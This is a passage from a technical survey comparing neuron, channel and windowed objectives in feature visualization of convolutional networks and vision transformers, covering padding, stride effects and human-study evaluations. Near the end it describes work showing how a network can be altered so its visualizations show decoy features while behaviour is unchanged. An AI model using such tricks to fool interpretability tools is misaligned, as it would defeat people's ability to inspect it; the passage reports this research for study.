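Kobayashi and Shouno compared the two objectives under the same settings. They maximized either the centre neuron of a channel or the channel's average, starting from a blank image 224 pixels wide and running 31 iterations of Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 and a very weak penalty on pixel values. They showed results for channel 18 in three layers, with receptive fields 11, 27 and 59 pixels wide. Even the largest of these fits into the image nine times without overlap, so the channel had room to repeat its pattern.

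For each channel, Kobayashi and Shouno also averaged the patches of real photographs that gave a neuron a positive activation. The neuron images resembled these averages. We would expect this in an early layer, because if a filter is linear and the patches are pure noise, the average of the patches that give a positive response is proportional to the filter. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are correlated, which blurs the average. In higher layers, the averages showed only broad tendencies, while activation maximization showed more detail.

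They considered the channel images good-looking but noted that the results varied with experimental conditions. They did not say which conditions, or measure the variation. The blank starting image may be one of them. On a uniform image, all the neurons away from the border are in the same state and contribute identical gradients, each shifted by the stride. The stride is 4 pixels in these three layers, so the combined gradient at first repeats every 4 pixels, and only differences that spread in from the border can break this pattern. Starting from noise would make activations higher at some positions than at others. A neuron objective doesn't have this symmetry because it targets a single position.

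The study is useful because it changes little besides the objective. But it covers early layers and its published comparison shows only one channel, so it doesn't establish that neuron images are generally more stable.

### Between one position and all of them

The neuron and channel objectives are the two ends of a range. Lucent's localgroup_weight objective covers a rectangular window of positions around a chosen point. It also takes a weight for each channel, so setting one channel's weight to 1 and the others to 0 limits it to that channel. A window of one position then gives the neuron objective, and a window as large as the feature map gives the channel objective, apart from a possible constant factor.

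The calculation for jitter suggests that, in the later VGG layers, separate copies should start to appear when the window is about eight positions wide. With a smaller window, the program would have to find one pattern that suits several neighbours. A local window therefore resembles jitter, but the researcher chooses its size deliberately and can use the same number of positions in every layer.

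Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, keep the whole feature map but change how they combine its activations. They wanted to compare features across layers and networks, which is difficult with single neurons because a neuron's picture depends on the size of its receptive field. A plain mean over the map cancels the effect of a preceding linear filter, as shown earlier. They therefore replace each activation with the largest one in the surrounding 3 × 3 positions, and then take the mean. They add that a plain mean may be enough if the activations come after a ReLU.

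This pooling also changes the spacing of repeats. In the earlier row of eight pixels that wraps around, a neuron fires wherever a 0 is followed by a 1. Pooling over three neighbouring positions gives these scores:

| Row | Channel sum | Sum after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 00001111 | 1 | 3 |
| 00110011 | 2 | 6 |
| 00100101 | 3 | 8 |
| 01010101 | 4 | 8 |

With pooling, repeats still raise the score, but three copies score as high as four because each copy also counts for its neighbours. This could leave patterns more space.

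Reinbold and Westermann's objective also multiplies the target channel's response by the square of the ratio between that response and the length of the whole response vector. If two channels both respond with 4, the ratio is about 0.71 and the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. An image that gives the target 3 and the other channel 0 scores 3. Unlike a plain channel objective, theirs therefore favours patterns that activate the target more than other channels.

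### Settings in recent work

Recent papers still vary in how precisely they describe their targets. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives a single formula for a "unit (neuron or channel)", so a reader can't tell from the formula alone whether to expect repeats. Longon specifies the centre neuron for all measurements and shows channel images next to the neuron images. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) sums the activations of several selected units. It also fixes the strength of every wave in the image and changes only the waves' phases, meaning where their peaks lie.

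Regularization can be as important as the target. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied feature visualization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images. They compared single channels with features from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network trained to separate a layer's activations into more specific features. The autoencoder features gave much clearer pictures, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the difference to the autoencoder. However, they tuned the settings separately for each target type. The final settings for channels included gradient smoothing and a penalty on differences between neighbouring values, while those for autoencoder features replaced both with a different penalty. The starting images also differed. Separate tuning shows each method at its best, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

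Their tuning runs include a clearer example of the effect of regularization alone. With weak random transformations, autoencoder feature 14 produced a muddy texture that resembled a crowd. With stronger transformations, the same feature produced a cable-like structure, which also appeared in the real images that activated it.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust the image until the distribution of activations in each channel matches the distribution for real images, instead of maximizing activations. They regard repeated patterns as a sign that a channel has too many high activations, so matching discourages repeats unless the real images contain them too. Maximizing a channel's average activation sets no limit on the number of high activations.

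## Does a channel detect the same feature at every position?

The neurons in a channel share one filter, so those whose receptive fields lie entirely inside the image detect the same feature at different positions. Neurons nearer the border also take in padding and can respond differently to the same pattern. Strides space neurons out without changing what they detect, so a pattern that falls between two neurons may not fully activate either.

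### Padding as a false edge

A 3 × 3 filter centered on the border of a grid extends past it, and most networks fill the missing positions with zeros (zero padding). On a uniform row 5 5 5 5, a filter with weights −1 and +1 outputs 0 everywhere inside the row. At the left end, it subtracts the padding's 0 from the first 5 and outputs 5, as if the image contained an edge there. According to *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023), at least 1.5 to 3 percent of the convolutional filters in deep networks specialize in locating this false edge.

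Each further layer carries the effect further in. A neuron escapes it only if its whole receptive field lies inside the image. For the 16-layer VGG network and an image 224 pixels wide, the receptive field formulas give these numbers:

| Layer | Neurons per channel | Neurons free of padding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 224 × 224 | 220 × 220 | 96% |
| conv2_2 | 112 × 112 | 106 × 106 | 90% |
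| conv3_3 | 56 × 56 | 46 × 46 | 67% |
| conv4_3 | 28 × 28 | 16 × 16 | 33% |
| conv5_3 | 14 × 14 | 2 × 2 | 2% |

The table counts any contact with padding, however slight, so many of the affected neurons may behave almost like the ones in the middle.

### Reading position from feature maps

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), Islam, Jia and Bruce tested whether trained networks carry usable information about position. They froze the weights of the 16-layer VGG network and a 152-layer ResNet, both trained on ImageNet. They trained one small convolutional layer to turn the feature maps into the same picture for every photograph, a smooth ramp in brightness from one side to the other. This read-out layer had no padding, so it could not find the border by itself.

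On new photographs, the correlation between the output and the ramp was 0.74 for VGG and 0.93 for ResNet. A read-out layer applied directly to the pixels reached only 0.01. A plain black image gave 0.75 and 0.99, so the result did not depend on what the photographs showed. Within VGG, the correlation rose from 0.10 for the first block to 0.66 for the fifth, as we would expect if the signal spreads inward from the border.

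Removing the padding from VGG lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. This supports padding as the main source, though the network was trained with padding, so removing it may have disrupted other things too. Islam and colleagues do not explain the remaining 0.38.

The read-out layer combines hundreds of channels, so it could recover the ramp even if every channel detected the same feature everywhere and just responded slightly more strongly on one side of the image. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) ranks individual channels by how much their activations change when the image is mirrored. But mirroring also reverses the objects, so a channel that detects left-facing dogs' heads would rank high even if it responded to them equally well at every position.

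### Effects far from the border

Even a single layer can detect position. Suppose a filter copies the value of each pixel's left neighbour. It turns the row 1 0 0 0 into 0 1 0 0, but 0 0 0 1 into 0 0 0 0, because the 1 would land beyond the end of the row. The largest output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with one 5 × 5 filter, followed by the maximum over all positions. It learned to distinguish a patch in the top left corner perfectly from the same patch in the bottom right.

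They then measured how far from the border a network can still detect position. They shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 × 56 pixels, placed each in the top left or bottom right of a black square, and surrounded the square with a black border of up to 512 pixels. ResNet-18 could still identify the corner with a border of 128 pixels. In an ordinary 224-pixel image, every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge. BagNet-33, whose receptive fields are only 33 pixels wide, failed far from the border. Position information reached further inward with ImageNet-trained weights than with random weights, so ordinary training seems to strengthen it.

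In another experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert compared ways of handling the border. They trained a small network to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom, so the network could also use height as a shortcut. They then tested it with the heights unchanged and swapped.

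| Border handling | Accuracy, same heights | Accuracy, swapped heights |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding (opposite edges join) | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding, so every weight meets every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

*Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that a lack of padding prevents networks from encoding position. This finding and the result in the first row can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Without padding, every neuron in a channel computes the same function of real pixels, so its activation doesn't depend on its own position. However, fewer neurons cover the pixels near the border, so the maximum or average over the whole channel still depends on where the object is.

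With the usual one-pixel zero padding, a 3 × 3 filter covers an interior position nine times but a corner only four times. In a channel picture, copies of a pattern near the border therefore tend to add less to the channel objective than copies in the middle.

### Blind spots and lopsided filters

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next. They gave the network an image of zeros, so any structure in the feature maps had to come from the network. The first layer's average map was uniform. The second layer's differed along its border, because the first layer's biases had made that layer's output nonzero while the padding around it was still zero. In later layers, these differences grew into lines across the maps.

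One of these lines coincided with a blind spot, where the detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7 percent. The same light scored high when the image was shifted up or down. Retraining the detector with mirror padding, which fills the border with reflected values, raised its average precision from 49.6 to 57 percent at a standard overlap threshold.

Padding can also affect the filters that a network learns. ResNet halves its grids with filters that move two positions at a time. If a grid has an even width and height, a 3 × 3 filter uses the padding on the left and top but stops before it reaches the padding on the right and bottom. With images 224 pixels wide, this happens at every halving, and some layers of ResNet learn filters that are lopsided on average. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained the networks on images 225 pixels wide, which use the padding evenly, and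 most of the lopsidedness disappeared. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.65 to 76.01 percent. VGG networks avoid the problem because their pooling layers use no padding.

In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) retrained a ResNet-based network that labels every pixel, with padding that treats values outside the image as missing. This raised the share of pixels that kept the right label when they shifted an image, relative to the unshifted result, from 95.42 to 98.06 percent. A lopsided pattern in a ResNet channel picture could therefore partly reflect the image size used in training.

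Other recent work finds position information in networks built for different tasks. *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025) reports that in an image generator this information starts at the borders and weakens towards the centre. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a drone planner that worked about as well without an explicit position cue as with one, and attributes this to zero padding.

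### Shifts smaller than the stride

Even away from the border, translation equivariance is exact only when the input shifts by a multiple of the layer's stride. For a layer with stride $s$, that is one in $s^2$ possible shifts, or one in 256 for conv5_3. Other shifts can change the values of the activations as well as their positions.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example in which max pooling over pairs turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. Shifting the row by one pixel, with the ends joined, changes the output to 1 1 1 1 and doubles the mean activation from 0.5 to 1. The channel objective is a mean of activations, so it can also depend on how a pattern lines up with the pooling grid.

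Zhang's fix is to take the maximum at every position, blur the result, and only then drop every second value. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 at every position after it, so the mean is now 0.75 in both cases. On ImageNet, blurring made ResNet-50's predictions up to 2.1 percentage points more consistent under shifts and slightly improved its accuracy.

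To separate this effect from that of padding, Zhang also tested a VGG network with circular padding on small images. Before the first pooling layer, the feature maps moved exactly with the image. After it, they did so only when the shift was a multiple of two pixels, and each further pooling layer doubled that multiple.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss measured how this affects classification. They made one-pixel changes to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ran them through six networks. When they shifted the crop taken from a larger photograph, the top prediction changed for about 5 to 14 percent of images in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet versions they list. When they shifted a small photograph on a black background, it changed for 11 to 29 percent.

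They also show that a channel's sum stays the same under such shifts if its activations vary smoothly enough across the image for the sampled values to determine the values in between. A detector that fires only when a part is exactly centred does not meet this condition. With a stride of 2, it may respond to a part on an even pixel and miss the same part on an odd one. In one of their examples, the last feature maps of two newer networks responded to an object at one position and not at all at another, while VGG's response kept roughly the same sum.

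Work from 2025 and 2026 has changed the proposed fixes more than the explanation of the problem. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still names the causes that Azulay and Weiss identified. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) adds a condition for normalization layers, which rescale activations. A normalization layer whose output moves correctly with whole-pixel shifts of its input does the same for fractional shifts only if it creates no frequencies too high for the grid to represent.

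Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, replaced VGG's position-specific final layers with global averages. This reduced the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining sensitivity was periodic, and they trace it to pooling, since the outputs recover when the shift is a multiple of the pooling step. (Transformers have a similar problem. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) raised the share of predictions unchanged by whole-pixel shifts from 83.7 to 99.2 percent in a small one.)

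### Comparing neuron images across positions

A channel picture combines neurons that padding affects with neurons that it doesn't, so it cannot show what each one responds to. Neuron pictures from a corner, an edge and the centre can. For conv4_3, where rows and columns run from 0 to 27, the comparison could go as follows:

1. Choose one channel and maximize its neurons at (0, 0), (14, 0) and (14, 14). Add (10, 10) as a control, because padding affects neither it nor the centre neuron.
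2. Use the same settings and several random starts for every position. Turn off random shifts of the image, which would mix in neighbouring neurons.
3. Check the control. If its starting noise is the centre neuron's noise moved by 32 pixels, the finished pictures should also match after a 32-pixel move. If they don't, the program is introducing differences of its own.
4. Compare only what can be visible. The corner neuron's receptive field includes just 50 × 50 pixels of the image, which correspond to the lower right part of the centre neuron's receptive field.
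5. Copy that part of the centre picture into the corner and measure the corner neuron's activation. If it is nearly as high as for the neuron's own picture, the corner neuron responds well to a cropped version of the same feature. If it is much lower, the neuron favours something else.
6. Repeat the runs with circular padding, which *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses to separate border effects from those of downsampling. All the neurons in the channel are then equivalent, so differences caused by the border should disappear.

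Zipser (2015), in *Node Specificity in Convolutional Deep Nets Depends on Receptive Field Position*, compared visualizations of neurons at different positions in the same channel, using a GoogLeNet trained on 869 categories of people and clothing. Neurons at three positions gave essentially the same pattern in a channel with small receptive fields. In a channel with large receptive fields, the pictures differed so much that Zipser thought nobody could guess they came from the same channel.

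Zipser also repeated the runs from random noise. For one channel, all three runs at one position showed a medium-sized torso. The runs at a second position showed a large face looking forward, and those at a third showed a large face turned to the side with two small figures behind it. The random starts therefore don't explain the differences between positions for this channel. For a later channel, the pictures varied widely even at a single position, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of position.

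The picture optimized for the whole torso-and-face channel had a consistent layout, with an older man in the centre, rows of small people on the left and a partly hidden figure on the right. This consistency is evidence of border effects. If all the neurons were equivalent and the image wrapped around, moving the whole scene by one stride would not change the objective, and random starts would put the man in different places.

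Zipser suggests that networks may learn to use these differences to recognize typical scene layouts, but does not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that a neuron near the border has only part of its receptive field inside the image, so a face that fits in the centre may not fit there. The best remaining pattern could then look quite different even if the network had learned nothing specific about that position. The fifth step above would help show whether the neuron still responds well to part of the pattern found at the centre.

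### Grid patterns and the stride

A regular grid in a channel picture can come from the way the network samples the image. For example, a channel might detect brightness and then apply max pooling over pairs of pixels. Each pair needs only one bright pixel to reach the maximum. The row 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 has a norm of 2 and a channel sum of 4, while a uniform row with the same norm has pixels of about 0.71 and a channel sum of only 2.8. The channel objective therefore favours stripes two pixels apart, even though the channel detects only brightness.

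Overlapping windows produce grids in another way. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, successive pixels alternate between falling into one window and two. In two dimensions, each pixel falls into one, two or four windows. If all weights equal 1, the gradient of the channel sum at each pixel equals this count, so the gradient contains a grid even without training.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues calculated such maps for whole networks by setting every weight to 1 and summing the last layer. ResNet's maps had a checkerboard pattern, while VGG's had none because its 2 × 2 pooling windows don't overlap. When they enlarged VGG's windows to 3 × 3, a checkerboard appeared. They did not generate channel pictures, and trained weights could strengthen or weaken the pattern.

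One can judge whether a grid in a published picture is an artifact by comparing its spacing in pixels with the strides of the target layer and the layers below it. A spacing of 8 pixels in a conv4_3 picture would be suspicious, especially if pictures of unrelated channels in that layer had the same spacing. A grid that came from the feature, such as the mesh of a fence, should also appear in the real images that activate the channel most.

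## Which objective shows most faithfully what a unit responds to?

A neuron picture usually shows what a filter detects more directly than a channel picture does, especially in deep layers. This judgement is based on reasoning about the mechanism. Three large experiments have tested whether feature visualization helps people predict a network's behaviour, but all three used the channel objective.

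### The argument for a single position

*Feature Visualization* mostly uses channel pictures to study individual features and recommends neuron pictures for some of the more complex ones. Fu goes further, treating the channel version as an artistic tool and arguing that anyone who wants to interpret a network has to look at single positions. Fu's reason is that a photograph contains the feature a given filter responds to in only a few places, if any, while maximizing the channel strengthens that feature everywhere.

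Fu's other reason comes from neuroscience. A researcher who records from a brain cell studies one receptive field, so the closest counterpart in a network is a neuron at one position. Bair, Pospisil and Pasupathy used this approach to compare AlexNet with V4, an intermediate visual area of the primate brain, and found similarities in how the two distinguish curved shapes.

Channel pictures have a good defence against the argument about photographs. All the neurons in a channel share their weights, so a reader can look at one copy of the pattern and ignore the rest. Some features, such as fur, grass or brick, do cover large parts of a photograph. Neuron pictures are unnatural too, since photographs don't show a dog's head floating in uniform grey.

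The reply works only if each copy looks as it would alone. The earlier twelve-pixel example showed that a copy may not, and neighbouring copies can distort each other much more in deep layers. Fu's conclusion therefore seems right for many deep channels but too strong for channels that detect textures.

### A texture unit and an object unit

The choice of objective matters most when two channels detect different kinds of features but their visualizations both show repeating patterns. Suppose two filters each cover six pixels of a twelve-pixel row that wraps around. Each pixel is 0 or 1, and a ReLU follows each filter. The texture filter has weights −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 and responds to fine stripes. The object filter has weights −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and responds to a bright spot with dark pixels on both sides.

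| Filter | Best window for one neuron | Activation | Row with repeats | Channel sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 010101 | 3 | 010101010101 | 18 |
| Object | 001100 | 2 | 001100110011 | 6 |

One spot on a dark row gives the object channel a sum of 2, two well-separated spots give 4, and the row with three spots scores higher still. Both channel pictures are therefore rows of stripes, and someone who saw only these might call both filters texture detectors. In the neuron pictures, stripes fill the texture filter's window, while the object filter's window contains one spot.

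The same reasoning applies to a real layer such as conv4_3 in the VGG network. With the channel objective, a fur channel and a wheel channel could both fill a 224-pixel image with repeats. With the neuron objective, the fur channel should give a patch of fur that fills the neuron's receptive field, and the wheel channel should give a single wheel. This prediction comes from the mechanism rather than from an experiment.

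The prediction can fail if the object is much smaller than the receptive field, because several copies may fit inside the window. It can also fail if a texture fades towards the edge of the window and looks like a round object. Random shifts during optimization can blur the difference between the objectives, so they should be off or small for this comparison.

Even a clear object doesn't settle the matter, as the fur channel that at first seemed to detect dogs' heads showed.

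### Ranking real images by mean or by peak

Researchers often check generated pictures against dataset examples, and they must again choose between one position and all of them. As Fu describes, Bair and Pospisil found the position of the strongest response in each of 50,000 images and ranked the image patches at those positions by that peak response. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) instead averaged the channel's activations over all positions and ranked whole photographs by that mean.

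The two rankings can disagree. Suppose a channel has 196 positions and responds strongly to dogs' heads and weakly to anything shaggy.

| Photograph | Activations | Mean | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 20 at 5 positions, 0 at the other 191 | 0.51 | 20 |
| Shaggy rug | 2 at all 196 positions | 2 | 2 |

The dog ranks first by peak but the rug ranks first by mean, even though no neuron's response to the rug exceeds a tenth of the dog's peak. The gap widens if the program averages the totals before applying the ReLU. For example, if the 191 other positions in the dog photograph have totals of −1 instead of 0, the photograph's mean falls to about −0.46.

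Mean-ranked photographs are suited to comparison with channel pictures, and peak-ranked patches to comparison with neuron pictures. A reader who compares a neuron picture of one dog's head with mean-ranked photographs of rugs might wrongly conclude that the neuron picture is misleading. In early layers, patches also have the advantage of leaving out most of the scene, but in the deepest layers the receptive field covers most of the photograph, so cropping removes little.

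### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

Borowski and colleagues tested how well pictures help people predict a channel's response. In their first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 channels of GoogLeNet. For each channel, they saw nine reference images that produced very high activations and nine that produced very low ones. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more strongly. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range to make the task as easy as possible.

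The synthetic reference images came from the channel objective with the settings in *Feature Visualization*. With these images, participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 percent of trials (the margin is two standard errors). With photographs as references, they chose correctly in 92 ± 2 percent and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

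A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without relevant experience, and covered 80 channels. In the same format, accuracy was 72 ± 4 percent with synthetic images and 91 ± 3 percent with photographs. Experience made no significant difference. When participants saw only one high-activation image, as readers of many papers do, accuracy fell to 64 ± 5 percent with a synthetic image and to 73 ± 4 percent with a photograph.

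Channel pictures thus contain useful information, but photographs contain more for this task. The comparison may unfairly favor photographs because the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how networks respond to natural images.

Participants had to say which of two new photographs had the higher mean activation for the channel. The synthetic images were made to maximize that same mean, and the reference photographs were those with the highest means. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the channel objective, but it doesn't test whether people can recognize the pattern that activates a single neuron.

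Borowski and colleagues also measured activations before the ReLU. As shown earlier, a channel's mean at that point hardly depends on how the last filter arranges its weights in space. For filters wider than one position, the experiment therefore couldn't test whether participants understood that arrangement, which does affect a neuron picture.

The synthetic images almost always produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. Repetition alone could produce such a gap, without driving any neuron far beyond its normal range. If all 196 neurons in the example above had an activation of 20, the mean would be about 39 times that of the dog photograph, although no neuron would exceed the highest activation in response to the dog.

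Borowski and colleagues also tried stopping the ascent once the synthetic images matched the photographs' activations. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. This may be partly because the activations were matched by mean, and a mean of 0.51 could come from a weak response at every position. A more informative comparison would use a neuron objective and stop when that neuron's activation matches its activation for the best real patch.

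### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

*Feature Visualization* argues that generated images separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. For example, the dataset examples for a unit that responds to dogs' eyes will include photographs of whole dogs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can use this supposed advantage.

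Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each partly covered by a plain square 90 pixels wide. One version had the square placed where it reduced the channel's mean activation the most, and the other had it placed where the mean stayed as high as possible. Participants had to choose the version that activated the channel more strongly. The experiment covered 18 channels of GoogLeNet, with 50 crowdworkers for each of five kinds of reference images. The two first authors also took the test.

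With synthetic images from the channel objective, crowdworkers were right in 67 ± 4 percent of trials. They averaged 66 to 67 percent with photographs and the other kinds of reference images, and 60 ± 3 percent with no references. The authors did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. Always picking the version whose covered pixels varied less, without using the references, gave the right answer in 63 percent of trials.

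One of the five conditions comes close to testing whether showing a single position helps. Zimmermann and colleagues blurred each reference photograph except for the square region that activated the channel most. This showed participants where to look, much as a neuron picture does, but they were no more accurate than with the other references. A neuron picture also removes the surroundings and strengthens the pattern, so it might still improve accuracy.

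Using the mean may also have made some trials hard regardless of the references. The square covers about 16 percent of a 224-pixel image. If a channel responds to a texture that fills the photograph evenly, the mean falls by roughly the same amount wherever the square is. If it responds to one small object, a square over the object removes nearly all of the response, and a square elsewhere removes almost none. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in response between the two versions, as we would expect from this, but the study didn't sort its channels into textures and objects.

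### Results across nine networks

The poor results could have come from settings that suit only GoogLeNet. To test this, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of experiment on 767 units from nine networks and collected 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks. They adjusted the number of optimization steps to each unit and used the strongest diversity term with which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

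Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every network where both were tested. Vision transformers were not included in this comparison because no synthetic images were made for them. Synthetic images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still more helpful for both.

For two versions of ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues also made the questions harder by choosing photographs that produced less extreme activations. When the photographs came from the 99th percentile of a channel's activations, participants who saw synthetic images did little better than chance. A picture of the most extreme response is therefore a poor guide to moderately strong responses, which are much more common.

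Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether people understand a channel more easily when its response is localized, and found no reliable relationship. A feature map with one clear peak might be expected to help, because the peak shows which part of the image matters. However, the participants saw images selected by their mean response, which can favour photographs in which the response is spread out.

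### What a direct comparison would need

None of these three experiments varied the objective. Borowski and colleagues mention pictures of single neurons only as a direction for future work. The ResNet34 study compared both objectives, but the researchers relied on their own judgment of the pictures and did not ask people to predict activations. The finding that photographs beat synthetic images therefore applies to channel pictures, and extending it to neuron pictures is a guess.

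A direct test could show one group neuron pictures and another group channel pictures, using the same channels and settings for both. Participants would judge which photograph has the higher mean activation in half the questions, and which has the higher peak activation in the other half. For texture channels, the two groups should perform about equally well. For object channels, neuron pictures should help more with questions about peaks. If they also helped more with questions about means, that would be strong evidence that repeats hide the feature.

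Such a test with two groups of participants would cost only about 350 dollars in payments, or about 700 dollars with separate groups for the two kinds of questions, before fees and rejected responses. This estimate is based on the study of nine networks, in which participants received 2.79 dollars each and 63 per condition were enough to collect 30 responses for each of 84 units.

### Problems that both objectives share

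Even the better objective might not make the pictures trustworthy. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone can alter a network so that its pictures have nothing to do with its normal behaviour. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during optimization, and it was 99.49 percent accurate. The classifier lets the original unit's signal through when the input is a photograph, but replaces it with a decoy unit's signal when the input is an optimized image. Gradient ascent then produces a picture of whatever the decoy responds to, such as the Mona Lisa. The alteration lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

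In a second trick, which needs no classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added an extra signal to each channel in one layer of ResNet-50, with a bias so negative that the signal stays at zero for every natural image. Optimized images usually produce much higher activations than natural ones, so they switch the signal on. All 512 channels in the layer then gave nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

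Switching to the neuron objective wouldn't defeat either trick. An attacker could train the classifier on neuron pictures too, and a single neuron can also exceed its maximum on natural images. Limiting each neuron's activation to its range on natural images should block the second trick. Görgün and colleagues take a similar approach by matching activations to those of real images.

There is also reason to doubt optimized images from unaltered networks. Geirhos and colleagues compared GoogLeNet's activations, layer by layer, for images optimized for its classes and photographs of the same classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, an optimized crocodile image produced activations about as similar to those for photographs of flowers or pizza as to those for photographs of crocodiles. The similarity rose only in later layers. The images were optimized for class scores, which have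 no position, so the result doesn't favour either the neuron or the channel objective. Repeating the analysis with neuron and channel images for a hidden layer would show whether the network processes one kind more like photographs.

In ResNet-50, 156 channels (0.69 percent) did not respond to any image in the ImageNet training set, yet their visualizations looked as ordinary as those of active channels. A visualization therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the pattern it shows. ResNet-18 had 8 silent channels and 100,585 silent neurons. If the 8 channels are all in the first layer, where each has 112 × 112 positions, they account for 100,352 of those neurons. Almost all the silent neurons would then be silent because of the filter their channel shares, and visualizing one neuron instead of the channel would not reveal this silence.

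What a unit does also depends on the layers that receive its output, and neither objective accounts for them. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that learned to judge shape from shading. Some of its units looked like edge detectors, but their outgoing connections showed that they helped distinguish convex from concave surfaces.

The deepest problem is that a maximum reveals little about the rest of a function. Take two units that depend on one brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1:

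$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \max(0,\; 10x - 9).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ reach their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$ and have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$, so the same pair of pictures fits both. But at $x = 0.8$, $f$ is 0.8 and $g$ is 0. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that, without strong assumptions about a function, knowing its highest and lowest points isn't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input gives a value closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks in general and even for convex functions.

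The proof applies to both one neuron's activation and a channel's mean. It rules out a guarantee, but visualizations can still be useful in practice, as the 82 percent accuracy in the first experiment shows. Real units may be simpler than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues found some preliminary evidence that people understand units better when the gradient changes direction less at the start of the ascent (the rank correlation between the size of the change and ease of understanding was −0.36).

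### Choosing the objective before seeing the pictures

Being able to switch between objectives creates a risk. An essay published by Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers adjust their methods until the pictures make sense to people. It compares this to exploratory data analysis, which can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it. Understandable pictures are therefore weak evidence that the units themselves are understandable.

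If a researcher makes a channel picture, finds it confusing, and publishes a neuron picture instead, the published set will make the layer look easier to understand than it is. It is safer to choose the objective, the position and the number of random starts in advance, and to publish the unclear pictures along with the clear ones. A researcher who suspects that a unit detects wheels can test this by covering the wheels in new photographs and measuring whether the unit's activation falls.

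## Do the three choices carry over to vision transformers?

The formulas for all three objectives carry over to vision transformers, but the explanations of why some images show a single object and others show repeats carry over only partly. Most published pictures of their hidden layers use the counterpart of the channel objective. There is little evidence about the neuron objective and hardly any about the layer objective.

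### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. ViT-B/16, a common version, has patches 16 pixels wide, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. This first step is a convolution with a large stride, as *Representation in Vision Transformers and Attentionless Models* points out. The network then adds to each token a position embedding, a vector that depends only on where the patch was. It also adds a class token, which collects information for the final classification. Some versions also add registers, which *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes as placeholders that give the network room for internal computation.

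The tokens pass through a stack of blocks (12 in ViT-B/16). Each block starts with attention, which lets every token draw on all the others. Leaving out some details, it replaces token $t_p$ with

$$t_p + \sum_q \alpha_{pq}\, v_q,$$

where $v_q$ is a linear function of token $q$. The weights $\alpha_{pq}$ are positive and add up to 1 for each $p$. They depend on how well a vector computed from token $p$, the query, matches a vector computed from token $q$, the key. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smoothed version of the ReLU called GELU, and compresses the result to 768 numbers again.

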